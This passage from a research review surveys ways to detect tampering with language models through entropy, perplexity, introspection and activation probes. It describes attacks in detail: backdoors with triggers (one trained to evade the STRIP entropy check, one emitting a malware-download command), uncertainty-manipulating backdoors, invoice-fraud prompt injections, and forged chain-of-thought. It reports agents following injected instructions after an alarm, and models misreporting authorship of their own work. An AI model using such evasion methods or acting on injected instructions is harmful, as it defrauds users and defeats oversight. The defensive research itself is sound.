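The intermediate layers may not be needed. At the final layer, Kendall's $\tau$ performed much worse on Gemma, with an AUROC of 0.46, but about the same on Qwen3, with 0.74. Average entropy at the final layer, a simpler measure, scored 0.91 on Llama and 0.92 on Qwen3, but only 0.64 on Gemma. The paper acknowledges that prompt length affects entropy but does not test a detector that uses length alone. If the harmful prompts were generally shorter or longer than the harmless ones, length could account for some of the separation.

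The experiment also provides little evidence about tampering by a third party. The positive examples were harmful requests, whereas the requests in a fraudster's email look harmless. The researchers also did not check whether any of the examples made a model misbehave.

### Uncertainty in the answer

A jailbroken model's first few words often determine whether it complies or refuses, so their probabilities might reveal an attack. Nikolenko and colleagues cite two detectors from 2025 that use these probabilities. Alshaalan and Rodrigues compared their method with one of them, a trained classifier called SPD. On a set of prompts for Llama-2-7B, SPD had an F1 score of 0.78 and their method had 0.82. On the attack data released with SPD, the classifier scored 0.90 and their method scored 0.98.

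The start of a reply therefore carries some information about jailbreaks. But a trained classifier can use any pattern in the probabilities, so SPD's success does not show that attacks make a model less confident. Also, an assistant that reads a fraudulent email has no reason to refuse, and its reply may begin the same way whichever account it later names.

Tran's experiments with false challenges and Obadinma and Zhu's with typos showed that tampering does not reliably make the answer itself less probable. Semantic entropy can also miss tampering. If a planted email misleads the assistant every time, all the answers name the fraudster's account and semantic entropy is zero.

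Kim, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-Path Fragility as an Uncertainty Signal in Large Language Models*, test whether a confident answer is fragile by switching off different sets of attention heads, the parts of a model that move information from one token to another. They measure how much the resulting versions of the model disagree, using the mutual information that Smith and Gal applied to images.

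Suppose an assistant gives the new account a probability of 0.97. We then run four versions of the model, each with some attention heads turned off. Two still give the new account 0.95, but the other two give 0.95 to the old account. The average prediction is an even split, with an entropy of 0.69 nats, while each version's own entropy is 0.20 nats. The mutual information is the difference, 0.49 nats, even though the intact model's prediction was almost certain.

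When models answered questions from a supplied text, this measure helped predict errors beyond what confidence and entropy could. In systems that already accept only confident answers, adding it roughly halved the remaining errors. It worked less well when models answered from memory. An assistant answering from a mailbox is working from supplied text, where the measure did better, but Kim and colleagues tested ordinary errors, not attacks. If several planted emails support the same account, the wrong answer may not be fragile.

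### Tampering that makes output too certain

Some attacks produce unusually high certainty. The clearest cases involve backdoors, which an attacker creates by tampering with a model's training. The model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger the attacker chose, and then it produces the output the attacker wants.

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) used this certainty to detect triggers in images. It makes many copies of an incoming image, superimposes a different picture on each and records the predicted classes. The predictions for a clean image vary with the added picture, but a strong trigger forces the same class almost every time, so the entropy of the predictions is abnormally low. For example, the entropy is 1.61 nats if ten copies of a clean traffic sign divide evenly among five classes, and zero if all ten copies of a triggered sign get the same class.

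The method depends on the trigger overpowering everything else in the image, and an attacker can train the model so that the trigger doesn't. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) added a training penalty for any shift in these entropy scores. Clean and triggered images then had nearly identical scores. The backdoor's success rate fell only from 99.97% to 95.16%, and accuracy on clean images fell only from 99.12% to 97.36%.

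Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ConfGuard*, found a similar pattern, which they call sequence lock, in language models. A backdoored model writes the attacker's text with very high confidence at every token, whereas ordinary text has points where several continuations are plausible. They attribute this to repetition. If an attacker poisons 10% of 10,000 training examples, three passes through the data train the model on the attacker's text 3,000 times and on each clean example only three times.

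ConfGuard counts consecutive output tokens to which the model gives a probability above 0.99, and stops the model when the count exceeds ten. It needs only the probability of each chosen token, so customers of a closed model could use it if the provider returns log probabilities.

Wang and colleagues tested the detection method on backdoored versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-7B. The triggers were rare words, a particular sentence structure, or the style of the Bible, Shakespeare or poetry. In the main test, the attacker's text was a command that downloads and runs a malicious program. Average detection rates for each model and dataset ranged from 94% to 99.8%, and average false-alarm rates from 1.4% to 18.6%. The highest average false-alarm rate was for Qwen on a set of common-sense questions, which the researchers suspect was in its training data.

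Two changes to the attacker's text, a web link and a hidden web-page button, made little difference to the results on Llama. But each backdoor always produced the same string, and an attacker who trained a model to express one message in many ways would probably weaken the repetition that causes the lock. Legitimate copying could also trigger the alarm, since an assistant that quotes a contract clause word for word may well give more than ten tokens in a row a probability above 0.99.

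A prompt injection that dictates exact wording might produce a similar run of confident tokens, but Wang and colleagues did not test one. In the invoice example, the fraudster needs only a short account number, which could end before the count of confident tokens reached eleven.

### Backdoors that change only the uncertainty

An attacker can also use a backdoor to change a model's probabilities while leaving its answers alone. Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty is Fragile*, did this on multiple-choice questions with six options. They fine-tuned four models, with 7 to 34 billion parameters, on 2,000 questions, half of which contained a trigger. One part of the training objective kept each model's original answer. The other pushed the probabilities on triggered questions towards a uniform distribution:

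$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U\,\|\,P)+\mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}}$$

Here $P$ is the model's distribution over the options, $U$ is the uniform one, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart they are, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this part. For example, a model could give its original answer a probability of 0.20 and each of the other five options 0.16. The answer stays the same, but the entropy is 1.788 nats, just below the six-option maximum of 1.792.

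The trigger raised uncertainty on 100% of test questions in most settings, though this measure is lenient because any increase counted as a success. The effect mostly carried over to medical questions and to prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning, except in Mistral-7B, where the success rates were 57% and 77%, respectively.

Defences tested on Mistral-7B did little to stop the attack. Further training on clean questions left its success rate at 100%, and deleting words that raised perplexity left it at 98%. Removing the 20% of parameters closest to zero lowered it to 77%.

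The attacker also chooses the target distribution. Zeng and colleagues tested only a uniform target, but the objective allows one that makes a doubtful answer look certain.

### Which way the probabilities move

| Tampering | What changes | Direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gibberish suffix | Perplexity of the input | Far up |
| Fluent optimised suffix | Entropy as the model reads the suffix | Up for many tokens, with ordinary overall perplexity |
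| Fluent planted document | Perplexity of the document | Up or down, depending on the subject |
| Typos and synonyms | Probability of the answer | Little change, sometimes up |
| False claim that the model accepts | Probability of the new answer | Often high |
| Backdoor with a fixed output | Probability of each output token | Up, close to 1 |
| Backdoor aimed at uncertainty | Probability of the unchanged answer | Down |

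An alarm for low confidence in the answer would reliably catch only the last of these, where the tampering has not changed the answer. The first three change how the model responds to the input, which such an alarm does not measure. In the other three, the answer is often at least as probable as an honest one.

Reversing the perplexity test to flag unusually fluent documents would raise the AUROC from 0.20 to 0.80 on the financial questions in *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, but would lower it to 0.24 on the set where ordinary perplexity scored 0.76. To choose the right version, a defender would need to know in advance which kind of document the attacker would imitate.

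Using both a lower and an upper limit would catch more kinds of tampering but would also raise more false alarms, because models are rightly confident about much of what they write. An attacker could still aim for the normal range between the limits, as the backdoor that evaded STRIP did. A fraudster who can only send email has much less control over the probabilities, but he may not need any. His notice of a change of bank can be as fluent as a genuine one, and an assistant copying the new account number from it may give each digit the same probability as when copying from a real supplier's email.

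## Experiments asking models whether their reasoning was altered

To answer a question about tampering, a model has to judge where its input came from, while a question about confidence requires it to weigh the evidence for its answer. Suppose someone adds a forged line to the assistant's notes stating that the supplier confirmed the new account by phone. An assistant that believes the line may be 95% sure of the new account, while one that rejects it as not its own may be 95% sure of the old one. Because both would report the same confidence, only the question about tampering can distinguish them.

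A language model keeps no separate record of what it wrote. Apart from rounding errors, it computes the same activations for a passage whether it chose the tokens itself or somebody else inserted them. It can therefore judge whether a passage is its own only by how likely it was to write that text. Suppose one set of notes in 100 is forged, a forger always adds the line about the phone call, and the assistant would write such a line itself 5% of the time. Seeing the line raises the probability of tampering from 1% to 17%. If the assistant would write it half the time, the probability rises only to 2%.

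### Warned models and altered reasoning

In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked four open-weight reasoning models (GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B) whether their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, had been altered. A defender would want a model to notice tampering, but the researchers were partly concerned that noticing could interfere with safety research. Safety researchers edit a model's reasoning to test whether its answer depends on it, and a model that noticed the edit might behave differently.

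The problems came from three benchmarks: 198 graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond), 200 multiple-choice questions from many subjects (MMLU-Pro) and 30 competition mathematics problems (AIME 2025). The researchers altered a random half of the reasoning traces. They warned each model that someone might or might not have modified its reasoning, and asked for a yes-or-no verdict. In one version, the model judged a finished trace. In the other, it received the first half of a trace and completed the reasoning before giving its verdict. In a separate test, the researchers told the models that a single step had changed, and how, and asked them to find it.

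| Edit | What the model had to do | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Insert an irrelevant sentence | Detect it | Generally the easiest edit to detect |
| Delete the second half | Detect it | Mostly not significantly better than chance on GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro |
| Swap in another model's reasoning on the same problem | Detect it | Near chance, sometimes below |
| Paraphrase the reasoning so far | Detect it | Near chance, sometimes below |
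| Insert an irrelevant sentence | Find it | 42.5% to 89.5% found on MMLU-Pro |
| Delete or paraphrase one step | Find it | Low single digits on MMLU-Pro |

Accuracy was modestly above the 50% expected from guessing, but often not significantly. A score must reach about 57% to be significant with 198 questions, and about 68% with 30, so the tests could have missed a weak ability but not a reliable one. In early trials without the warning, accuracy stayed at chance, and the models' output didn't mention the changes even when half their reasoning was missing or all of it came from another model.

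The inserted sentence was always the same statement about the Amazon rainforest and the climate, which is easy to notice in a geometry proof. When Napa and colleagues replaced it with a sentence relevant to the problem but that did not follow from the previous step, accuracy fell well below 50%. A model that always answered "no" would have scored 50%, so the models must also have raised false alarms or given replies that the scoring program could not read.

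Some successes required more than spotting an odd topic. Qwen3 detected that the answer labels in one trace had shifted, so that B stood for what the question called C. Kimi detected a deleted step because the reasoning went through options A to G and then jumped to I. In another case, Kimi flagged the rainforest sentence and still answered the question correctly. The sentence was a sound reason to report tampering but didn't give the model a reason to be less confident in its answer.

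The researchers also gave each model traces written by a different model, half of them altered, and told it so. On MMLU-Pro, no model was significantly better at detecting changes to its own reasoning than to another model's. Samples of this size could miss a difference of less than about 10 percentage points. Still, the result suggests that the models were looking for bad reasoning in general rather than recognising their own. A separate program that checked the reasoning might then detect changes as well as the model itself.

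### Edits that change the outcome

Most of these edits were not designed to mislead. A paraphrase keeps the meaning, and the rainforest sentence is irrelevant to the answer. Another model's reasoning may reach a wrong answer, but nobody chose it for that reason. A forged phone confirmation is different because it changes what the assistant should do, which could make it more persuasive or easier to notice.

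*Current LLMs seem to rarely detect CoT tampering*, posted to the AI Alignment Forum in November 2025, gives some reason to expect the second. In these earlier experiments, Cywiński, Bussmann and colleagues edited the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on mathematics problems. According to Napa and colleagues, the models rarely flagged the edits, but noticed them more often when the edits contradicted instructions or affected a decision. A company could use this by telling its assistant never to accept a change of bank without a named employee's approval, so that a forged note that skips the approval would contradict an instruction. But a model that objects to such a note may have noticed only the broken rule, in which case it would object just as much if it had written the note itself by mistake.

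### Closed models and words put in their mouths

Napa and colleagues suspect that closed frontier models would do better, but could not test them because the developers do not let customers edit the hidden reasoning. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, partly worked around this restriction by prefilling, which some developers allow and which means writing the beginning of a reply for the model to continue. For the closed models, the researchers opened a block of imitation reasoning in the visible reply, which is not the same as altering the model's real hidden reasoning.

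The researchers asked models about harmless preferences, such as independent games versus blockbusters, and kept only the questions that a model answered the same way in all seven wordings. They then inserted text arguing for the opposite choice as the model's reasoning, as roughly the first 25 words of its answer, or as a complete earlier reply. After the model continued, they asked it whether someone else had written any of its earlier text.

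Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 disowned between 9% of insertions and 35%, depending on the type, and never disowned unaltered text. It did best on imitation reasoning, where averaging its success on altered and unaltered text gives an accuracy of 68%. That is little better than the open models' scores, but the average doesn't show how often a model raises false alarms. A model that caught 68% of alterations and wrongly flagged 32% of clean text would have the same accuracy. Because Opus 4.5 raised no false alarms, its disowning a passage is strong evidence of tampering, though its failure to do so is only weak evidence that the text is unaltered.

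Detection depended heavily on how the question was worded. With the most effective prompting that Wang and colleagues tried, Claude Opus 4.5 detected 95% of the imitation reasoning. Warning models before they continued the text also raised detection, but it made them disown more unaltered text.

Whether the model disowned the inserted text was only loosely related to whether it followed it. After imitation reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 moved away from the inserted preference 49% of the time. In 25% of all trials it did so without disowning the text, and in another 11% it disowned the text but followed it anyway. When the insertion was the start of the answer, the model disowned the text but followed it in 28% of trials, and moved away without disowning it in 12%. An assistant could therefore report that somebody had forged its notes and still follow them by naming the fraudster's account.

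When another model rewrote the imitation reasoning in its own style, Anthropic's models became much more likely to disown the reasoning, but the rewriting had little consistent effect on whether they followed it. That depended mainly on whether the reasoning contradicted their usual preference. This is a problem in the invoice case, because a forger can imitate the assistant's style and the assistant has no settled preference between two account numbers.

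Tests on longer transcripts exposed some misleading cues. Several models, including GPT-5.2, were more likely to claim coding work as their own if it had succeeded. Hidden formatting tags accidentally added by the testing software also changed the results, and Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned them when explaining its verdicts. Claude Opus 4.6 denied producing most of its own successful coding runs, so the absence of false alarms on questions about games does not carry over to other work.

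Wang and colleagues then used 2,772 test items built from ordinary conversations, in which they could replace one of the assistant's turns and leave the rest unchanged. When asked directly, Claude Opus 4.6 distinguished replaced turns from original ones with an AUROC of 0.80, the best of 14 models. When asked only to continue the conversation, the models almost never mentioned the replacement, and only the two Claude Opus models ever did.

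### What a model checks when it disowns a word

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) looked inside the model for the basis of its judgements about whether it meant to produce an output. Lindsey showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but forced the reply to be a random word such as "bread". When asked in the next turn whether they had meant to say that, the models typically replied that the word was an accident.

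Lindsey then repeated the exchange while adding a pattern associated with "bread" to the model's activations before the forced word. The model's answers then often described the word as intended and gave a made-up reason for it. Adding the pattern later, during the question about intent, did not have a similar effect. The answers must therefore have depended on something the model computed before the word appeared, not only on the text. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and Lindsey stresses that such abilities are highly unreliable and depend on context.

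The mechanism has a weakness as a defence because it checks whether the word was expected, and an attacker may be able to create that expectation. Lindsey created it by changing activations directly. An attacker cannot do that, but earlier text also changes activations. If a planted email mentions a phone call with the supplier, a forged note about that call may look like something the assistant was about to write.

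### Probabilities that react while the model says nothing

If models judge authorship by how expected a text is, token probabilities might reveal an edit the model does not report. Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, tested this on answers instead of reasoning. While 19 open-weight models answered simple factual questions, a program replaced every "the" they wrote with an unrelated word, such as "scarf" or "canoe", and let them continue from the altered text. Nobody warned the models about the replacements or asked about them.

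For all 19 models, the average surprise at the model's next tokens was higher in the eight tokens after each replacement than in an unaltered answer. The rise ranged from 0.06 to 0.54 nats per token, or 6% to 72% higher perplexity. Entropy also rose. Yet the share of replies that remarked on an odd word ranged from 1% to 46%, and fewer than one in a thousand replies stated that a word had been substituted. The remarks usually attributed the odd word to a typo, a joke by the model or a mistake in the user's question.

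How much a model's internal surprise rose did not predict how often its replies commented on the odd word. GPT-OSS-20B had the largest rise, but 13% of its replies included a comment on the word. The rise in Qwen2.5-14B was a third as large, and 46% of its replies included one.

Cetoli's result shows that a model's probabilities can contain information about an edit that doesn't appear in its words, but it does not provide a detector. A nonsense word would probably disturb the next few tokens no matter who wrote it, and the repeated replacements made most replies incoherent. The comparison was also with the average over a whole clean answer rather than with the same point in that answer. A fluent forged note could cause a much smaller rise, or none.

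### Confidence in the answer after altered reasoning

Editing a model's reasoning might make it less confident in its final answer even if its output doesn't mention the edit. Two experiments come close to testing this. Kadavath and colleagues gave models misleading hints, and Obadinma and Zhu edited intermediate confidence scores, but neither group inserted a persuasive false step into reasoning that the model treated as its own.

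Experiments that plant false steps in a model's reasoning have mostly measured whether the model still reaches the correct answer. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) started from correct reasoning and changed one step at a fixed point. The changes included harmless paraphrases, random characters, unrelated text from Wikipedia, wrong continuations and invented facts. The models mostly recovered. High confidence is justified after a recovery, so an average over all altered traces would mix justified and misplaced confidence. A fair test would report confidence separately for traces where the model recovered and traces where it didn't, and compare both with traces that were only paraphrased.

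Even stable confidence in a wrong answer would be hard to interpret, because the answer may not depend on the written reasoning. In a pilot study, *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter* (2026) replaced a model's activations on its reasoning with activations from a run without reasoning, and measured how much the likelihood of the answer changed. It often changed little, especially on question answering. In some arithmetic and logic problems, short stretches of reasoning did affect the likelihood. An edit outside those stretches would leave the answer and its probability unchanged, whether or not the model could detect tampering.

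Napa and colleagues tested the models as released. They suggest that further training could make models better at noticing edits, and they expect that newer models might do much better even without it. Wang and colleagues' 95% shows that the result can already depend heavily on how researchers ask, at least for text that contradicts a firm preference of the model.

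## Experiments on internal probes

Probes look for reactions to tampering one step before token probabilities, in the activations from which a model computes them.

### Building a linear probe

A training program builds a linear probe for prompt injection by adjusting $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ until the score $z=\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}+b$ is high for injected inputs and low for clean ones. Real activation vectors contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Let $\mathbf{w}=(2,-1)$ and $b=-1$. If an email with a hidden instruction produces the vector $(1.5,\,0.5)$, the score is $3-0.5-1=1.5$, which converts to a 0.82 probability of injection. If an ordinary email produces $(0.2,\,0.4)$, the score is $0.4-0.4-1=-1$ and the probability is 0.27. The training program penalises each example by the negative logarithm of the probability that the probe gave to the correct label. The penalty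 is 0.20 for the injected email and 0.31 for the ordinary one. A clean email with the same score as the injected one would have a penalty of 1.70. The program adjusts $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ to lower the average penalty, and the language model does not change.

A probe has thousands of weights, so it can fit its training examples using coincidences, such as a sender's name that appears only in the attacks. Researchers therefore test it on examples it did not train on. Splitting one set of emails at random is a weak test, because near-copies of the same attack end up in both the training and test data. A harder test uses types of attack that were missing from the training data. Even then, a high score shows only that the activations contain information about the label. The model may not use that information when it chooses its answer.

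### TaskTracker

TaskTracker, an influential early system, compares a model's activations before and after it reads outside text. In *Get my drift?*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024) reasoned that text containing only information should leave the model with just the user's task, while an injected instruction adds another. If the user asks for a summary of an email, for example, TaskTracker records the activations when the model has only the request, records them again when it also has the email, and subtracts one vector from the other. A linear probe then classifies the difference. To strengthen the signal, the researchers had the model process a prompt asking it to list the requests it was about to carry out, though they later found that this might not be necessary.

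The training data contained only harmless injected tasks, such as trivia questions, while the test data added jailbreaks, malicious requests and programming tasks. On six models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, the probe at the best layer tested had an AUROC of at least 0.994. At the first layer, the AUROCs were only 0.62 to 0.83, so most of the useful information appeared in later layers.

A probe could reach such scores by detecting any sudden change of subject, so Abdelnabi and colleagues also tested the smallest model with clean texts that closely resembled the injected ones. The injected texts contained an instruction to answer a question about the surrounding paragraph. The clean texts contained similar questions as ordinary prose, in the style of "you may be wondering". Probes at two early layers did little better than guessing, with AUROCs of 0.62 and 0.58, but probes at three later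 layers scored about 0.99. The later probes could therefore distinguish a question addressed to the model from one mentioned in passing. But the injected questions all began with the same stock phrase, which may have made the test easier.

The result was weaker on a private collection of about 13,000 examples that included long documents, several languages and unusual encodings. The probe scored 0.934, while a commercial classifier trained on similar data scored 0.959. After retraining on such data, the probe scored 0.989.

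TaskTracker detects whether a model has read an injected task, not whether it has carried the task out. In a version that measures the distance between activations, the distances were similar in both cases. TaskTracker would probably also miss the fraudster's plain notice of a change of bank, because the notice gives the assistant no additional task.

### Probes on AI agents

An agent works in several steps, and an attack can arrive in the result of any tool it calls. Dong and colleagues tested probes under these conditions in AgentDojo, a simulated environment where agents manage a bank account, a messaging workspace, travel bookings, and an office mailbox and calendar. They combined these four task suites with six ways of wording an injection and four sets of agent instructions, which gave 92 usable settings. An agent encounters an injection only if it opens the item that contains it, so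 these settings also supplied many clean turns.

The probes were trained on eight settings from the messaging and office suites. The strictest test used 16 settings from banking and travel, with wordings and agent instructions also absent from training. The table gives the AUROC on this test for eight open-weight models and the share of injections that succeeded across all the runs collected for each model.

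| Model | Parameters | AUROC | Best layer | Attack success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 2 billion | 0.979 | 7 of 24 | 3.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 0.976 | 34 of 36 | 24.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 billion | 0.934 | 2 of 32 | 13.0% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 20 billion | 0.977 | 20 of 24 | 15.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27 billion | 0.936 | 18 of 64 | 12.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 31 billion | 0.951 | 53 of 60 | 2.8% |
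| GLM-5.2 | 753 billion | 0.949 | 38 of 78 | 0.4% |
| Kimi-K3 | 2.8 trillion | 0.960 or 0.977 | 92 of 93 | 1.5% |

The paper's main text gives the higher figure for Kimi-K3, and an appendix gives the lower one. Probes with random weights averaged 0.46 to 0.59.

The AUROCs are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose each model's best layer by its score on the test data. This matters little for Qwen3-8B, whose probes averaged about 0.95 across all layers. For Qwen3.5-9B, probes at a comparable position averaged only 0.72 across layers but reached 0.93 at the best layer. A company would have to choose the layer using separate data.

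A strong probe signal did not make a model resistant to attack. The probe on Qwen3-8B scored higher than the one on GLM-5.2, yet attacks on Qwen3-8B succeeded about 60 times as often.

Probes needed little training data. On Qwen3-8B, 256 examples were enough for an AUROC of 0.909, and on GLM-5.2 a probe trained on a single setting scored 0.944. The full Qwen3-8B probe scored 0.965 on two other collections of agent attacks. A probe trained on English data scored 0.940 on a Chinese version of AgentDojo. Linear probes also did better on average than small neural networks, which have more capacity.

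The information seems to come from learning to predict text rather than from later safety training. Dong and colleagues ran the same transcripts through base versions of two of the models, which had not yet learned to act as assistants, and the probes scored 0.964 and 0.945. In the finished models, the signal was strongest just before the model began to write. The best probe for Qwen3-8B scored 0.935 after the model had written its reasoning and 0.794 after it had also written its tool call.

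When Qwen3-8B read transcripts from the other models, its probe detected injections about as well as each model's own probe did. A business that rents a closed model could therefore run a small open model beside it and probe that instead. The result suggests that much of the signal comes from the text, which any competent model can read, rather than from a reaction specific to the model under attack.

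When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B probes to predict eventual attack success instead of exposure, AUROCs fell to between 0.825 and 0.891, depending on the test set. Activations at a single step therefore contained more information about exposure than about later compromise, which may also depend on steps the agent has not yet taken.

Dong and colleagues also tried two attacks without fixed wording. In one, another language model repeatedly rewrote the injected text, and the researchers kept 500 runs in which the agent obeyed a rewrite. One successful rewrite turned an order to change a password into the first item on a landlord's list of required actions. The best probes, without retraining, scored 0.999 on Qwen3-8B and 0.992 on Gemma-4-31B. But the search selected rewrites that fooled the agent, regardless of the probe's score, so it did not simulate the informed attacker that Carlini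 and Wagner had called for.

The other attack added an instruction not to represent the injection internally. The best probes still scored 1.000 and 0.956. This is weak evidence of robustness, because the added instruction is conspicuous in a tool result and may have made the injection easier to detect.

### From signal to action

To find out why models follow injected instructions that a probe can detect in their activations, Dong and colleagues examined 634 turns in which Qwen3-8B was exposed to an injection and the probe had raised an alarm. The turns came from two of the hardest banking and travel settings. GPT-5.4 classified Qwen3-8B's reasoning and action at each turn.

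- In 298 turns (47.0%), the reasoning recognised a risk, but the model did not follow through with a successful defence.
- In 196 turns (30.9%), the reasoning never discussed the risk. In 26 of these there was no reasoning at all.
- In 140 turns (22.1%), the model made an explicit defensive judgement and took an action that did not advance the attack.

When the assistant's turn was defensive, the attack eventually failed in 93% of cases. But defensive turns made up only 48% of those in which the attack eventually failed, so many attacks failed without an explicit defence at that step. In almost half of the turns examined, the largest group, concern appeared in the assistant's reasoning but not in its action. This resembles Claude Opus 4.5's behaviour in the prefill experiments, where it sometimes disowned inserted text and followed it anyway. In nearly a third of the turns, a company that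 waited for the assistant to object would have received no warning.

The researchers then used the probe to trigger a reminder. Whenever the probe's estimate exceeded 0.5, their software began the model's reasoning with a short statement that the tool's output might contain an injected task, and that the model must not carry out that task and must return to the user's request. The reminder stayed active for the next three turns. For comparison, they also inserted it at every turn, and tried a simpler defence that attached a warning to every tool result.

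In the table, the number before each slash is the percentage of attacks that succeeded in eight hard settings. The number after it is the percentage of ordinary tasks the model completed when there was no attack.

| Model | No defence | Warning on every tool result | Reasoning reminder at every turn | Reasoning reminder after an alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2 / 65.6 | 18.2 / 68.0 | 3.6 / 54.3 | 2.9 / 69.1 |
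| Qwen3.5-2B | 7.7 / 50.7 | 8.5 / 47.9 | 2.3 / 29.2 | 3.2 / 50.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 43.2 / 93.8 | 7.6 / 90.7 | 2.7 / 82.6 | 3.0 / 88.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 34.6 / 92.4 | 0.1 / 89.0 | 0.0 / 82.4 | 0.0 / 89.7 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 44.0 / 70.6 | 15.0 / 66.3 | 7.0 / 56.0 | 7.0 / 66.8 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.9 / 91.4 | 0.0 / 93.5 | 0.0 / 91.1 | 0.0 / 91.8 |

The reminder provided the protection, and the probe reduced the reminder's interference with ordinary tasks. Attacks succeeded about equally often whether the reminder appeared at every turn or only after the probe raised an alarm. But showing it at every turn lowered the completion rate on ordinary tasks by 10 to 22 percentage points on five of the six models. When it appeared only after an alarm, the largest drop was 5.6 points, on Qwen3.5-9B, and two models completed slightly more tasks than they did without the reminder. Each completion rate comes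 from 291 runs, so differences of two or three points may be due to chance.

On Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-31B, the simple warning stopped nearly every attack with similar drawbacks, so a probe added almost nothing. The probe was more useful on models where the warning tended to have no effect.

In 4,260 runs at various alarm thresholds, Dong and colleagues found 108 attacks that succeeded even after an alarm and a reminder. In one, Qwen3-8B was looking for a restaurant in Paris. It repeated the user's request in its reasoning and settled on a suitable café, then sent an email to the attacker's address.

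### A two-way question about injection

Dong and colleagues also found a signal that the model expresses through its token probabilities, which can be read without access to its activations. They inserted a few words at the start of the model's private reasoning, as though it were pausing to diagnose its situation, and gave it two lettered options, a statement such as "Prompt-injection risk is present" and its negation. They then measured the probability of each option's letter as the next token, without letting the model write a reply.

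Models can favour the letter A regardless of what it stands for, so the researchers asked each question twice and swapped the options. The model's belief in a statement $c$ on input $x$ is

$$s_c(x)=\tfrac12\left[P_{\text{base}}(\mathrm{A}\mid x,c)+P_{\text{swap}}(\mathrm{B}\mid x,c)\right].$$

If the model gives the statement 0.80 when it is option A and 0.60 when it is option B, its belief is 0.70.

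The researchers tested 128 statements, including 32 unrelated controls. In seven of the eight models, belief in the best statement separated exposed turns from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.837 to 0.947. In the eighth, Qwen3.5-2B, the best statement reached 0.753. This model also gave more probability to tokens other than the two letters, which made its readings noisier.

The researchers picked each model's best statement after seeing the results, so a defender who had to choose one in advance would probably do worse. The AUROCs below, converted from the paper's normalised scores, show how much performance depends on the statement's wording.

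| Model | "Prompt-injection risk is present" | "A tool output contains a directive about how I should respond" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Kimi-K3 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

The obvious question about prompt injection worked moderately well on every model. A question about a concrete sign of an attack worked better on five models and worse on three.

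The researchers also ranked the statements by how well they accounted for both the probe's scores and exposure. For Gemma-4-31B, GLM-5.2 and Kimi-K3, the top statement was about injected instructions influencing what the model was about to do. Attacks on these three models succeeded 1.6% of the time on average, compared with 13.6% on the other five. This may be because a model resists better when it connects signs of an attack to its next step, but eight models are too few to establish this.

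Of the signals in these experiments, this belief score comes closest to an expressed warning of tampering that a company could use. Unlike confidence, which is about the answer, it describes the input. For example, an assistant that rejects a hidden order to replace the supplier's account number may be 95% sure of the old account and also give a probability of 0.90 to the statement that a tool output contains a directive. The belief score is also available before the assistant chooses an answer, and honest but vague evidence should not raise it.

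The belief is still not the probability of planted evidence that Bayes' rule requires. Dong and colleagues measured how well beliefs ranked exposed turns above clean ones, but not whether 70% of turns with a belief of 0.70 contained an attack. The statements also mostly describe instructions, so they may do little to reveal a false notice that contains none. The method requires inserting text into the model's reasoning and reading token probabilities, which not every customer can do. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can do both without training a probe.

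Researchers can also combine a question with a probe. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) appended a short instruction to classify the user's message, then applied a probe to the activations at that point. This raised the AUROC by up to 0.04 on types of data absent from training. Asking the model to sort messages under meaningless labels helped about as much as asking whether they were malicious, so the improvement did not depend on telling the model what to look for.

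### Probes for correctness and uncertainty

Probes that estimate whether a model's answer is right are an internal counterpart of expressed confidence. They are trained on questions labeled by whether the model answered them correctly. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) used a probe to predict whether a model's program would pass its tests before the model wrote any of it. The probe's AUROC was 0.881, compared with 0.657 for a prediction based on prompt length.

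*Detection Without Correction* (2026) found that confidence computed from token probabilities detected errors better than activation probes did in six of the seven models with more than 410 million parameters. The probes' remaining advantage was that they could flag possible errors before the model wrote anything.

*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trained probes to predict semantic entropy instead of correctness. Measuring semantic entropy directly requires several answers to each question, but the probes predicted it from a single set of activations, even before the model began its answer. On unfamiliar tasks, they detected wrong answers better than probes trained on correctness, but they did worse on familiar ones.

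A perfect semantic entropy probe would still miss wrong answers that the model repeats every time, because semantic entropy misses them too. Such answers are common even without an attacker. *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (2026) studied systems that retrieve documents and answer from them. Repeated sampling produced no disagreement for 42% of wrong answers in one type of system and 59% in another. More sampling did not remove the problem. On one set of questions that require combining several documents, 68% of the errors still showed no disagreement after 20 samples.

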